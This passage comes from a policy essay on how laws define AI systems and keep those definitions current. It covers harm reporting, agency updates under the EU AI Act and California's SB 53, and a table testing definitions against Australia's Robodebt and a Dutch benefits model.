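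Regulators can also learn from reported harms which systems a definition should cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for reporting harm, modelled on those for aircraft, vaccines and cyberattacks. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could report voluntarily. The paper suggests starting with a narrow list of harms, because important cases were hard to find in earlier systems that collected too much, and then widening the list as reports come in.

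California has repeatedly amended its data breach law, which the report cites, to cover more kinds of data. The 2002 version required companies to tell people about the loss of details such as Social Security and bank account numbers. Legislators later added medical records, passwords, data from licence-plate readers, fingerprints and genetic data. These amendments kept the list useful, but each addition had to go through the legislature.

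Reporting also has drawbacks. The California report cites an estimate that the federal system for cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though it says the benefits are probably larger. It also cites evidence that few people comply with some mandatory systems, such as the one for reactions to vaccines. Companies are more likely to report when they share an interest in fixing the problem or get some legal protection for reporting.

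A reporting duty can reveal a gap in a legal definition only if the duty covers more systems than the definition does. The federal crash-reporting order produced evidence on driver assistance because it covered those systems as well as autonomous ones. If companies had to report only crashes of "autonomous vehicles", the reports would leave out Level 2 cars, and legislators might conclude that the definition had missed very little.

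Public registers have the same weakness. US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a 2020 order. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies that had listed any uses. A register organised by purpose would also include tools that officials do not regard as AI, such as licence-plate readers. For example, a city could list all software that helps decide who gets housing, whatever method it uses.

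### Letting an agency update the definition

If the law allows it, an agency can change a definition faster than a legislature can. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission can update the compute threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

EU treaties limit this power to the non-essential parts of a law. The Commission can change the number in Article 51 and add new high-risk uses in areas already on the Act's list. It cannot remove the requirement that an AI system "infers" or add a whole new area such as companionship, so changes like these need new legislation.

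When the US Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Legislators who want an agency to be able to revise a definition should therefore give it that power explicitly.

California chose a weaker arrangement for SB 53, whose yearly review only produces recommendations. The review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and the first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. It doesn't cover "catastrophic risk", so nobody has to review that definition's requirement of more than 50 victims in a single incident.

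Legislators have reasons not to let an agency update definitions. Arnold and Bernardo name three common worries: companies cannot plan if the rules keep changing, the agency may extend its power too far, and its staff may not know enough. They suggest fixed review dates, more resources and a clause stating the law's purpose. The clause might limit updates to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" and to models that materially increase a named risk.

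A purpose clause can also keep a law tied to the vivid example it was written around. Arnold and Bernardo count it as overreach if an agency uses a law on extreme risks to regulate "mundane online chatbots". The Center for Data Innovation similarly wants frontier laws to be based on capability, and other laws to address harm from how people deploy AI. That division makes sense if the other laws exist. Without them, an agency bound by a purpose clause about extreme risks could be unable to extend the definition to chatbots, even as deaths linked to them accumulated.

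### Two methods applied to a benefits program

Australia's Robodebt program would probably fall outside the EU AI Act. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) also interprets the Act as not covering traditional rule-based systems, even complex ones in high-risk uses.

Testing the draft on real systems could have exposed this gap. The Australian settlement was public in 2021, more than two years before EU negotiators agreed on the final text. The table compares the Act's approach with a wider wording, "any software that an authority uses to check, pay or reclaim benefits".

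| Program | Harmful? | EU AI Act | Wider wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch model that chose childcare claims for checks | Yes | Probably covered | Covered |
| Australian income averaging | Yes | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Spreadsheet that multiplies a fixed weekly payment by the number of weeks | No | Not covered | Covered |
| Assistant that drafts appointment letters | No | Not high-risk | Not covered |

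The wider wording covers both harmful programs, but also a harmless spreadsheet. It applies only to benefits, so it does not cover spreadsheets used elsewhere. Four programs are far too few for a real test, but they are enough to show negotiators what the word "infers" leaves out.

A law that covers programs by default could then exempt the spreadsheet. Suppose an authority can get an exemption by showing that its program gives the right answer in 200 closed cases where staff have already checked the person's payslips. The spreadsheet should pass easily, but income averaging would fail if many of the 200 people had irregular earnings.

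The authority would still have to run the test honestly. Australian officials received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the scheme went ahead. An authority that disregards its own lawyers might also choose 200 people with steady jobs for the test. The law would therefore need to require someone else to draw the sample, and the results to be published before the first demand for repayment goes out.
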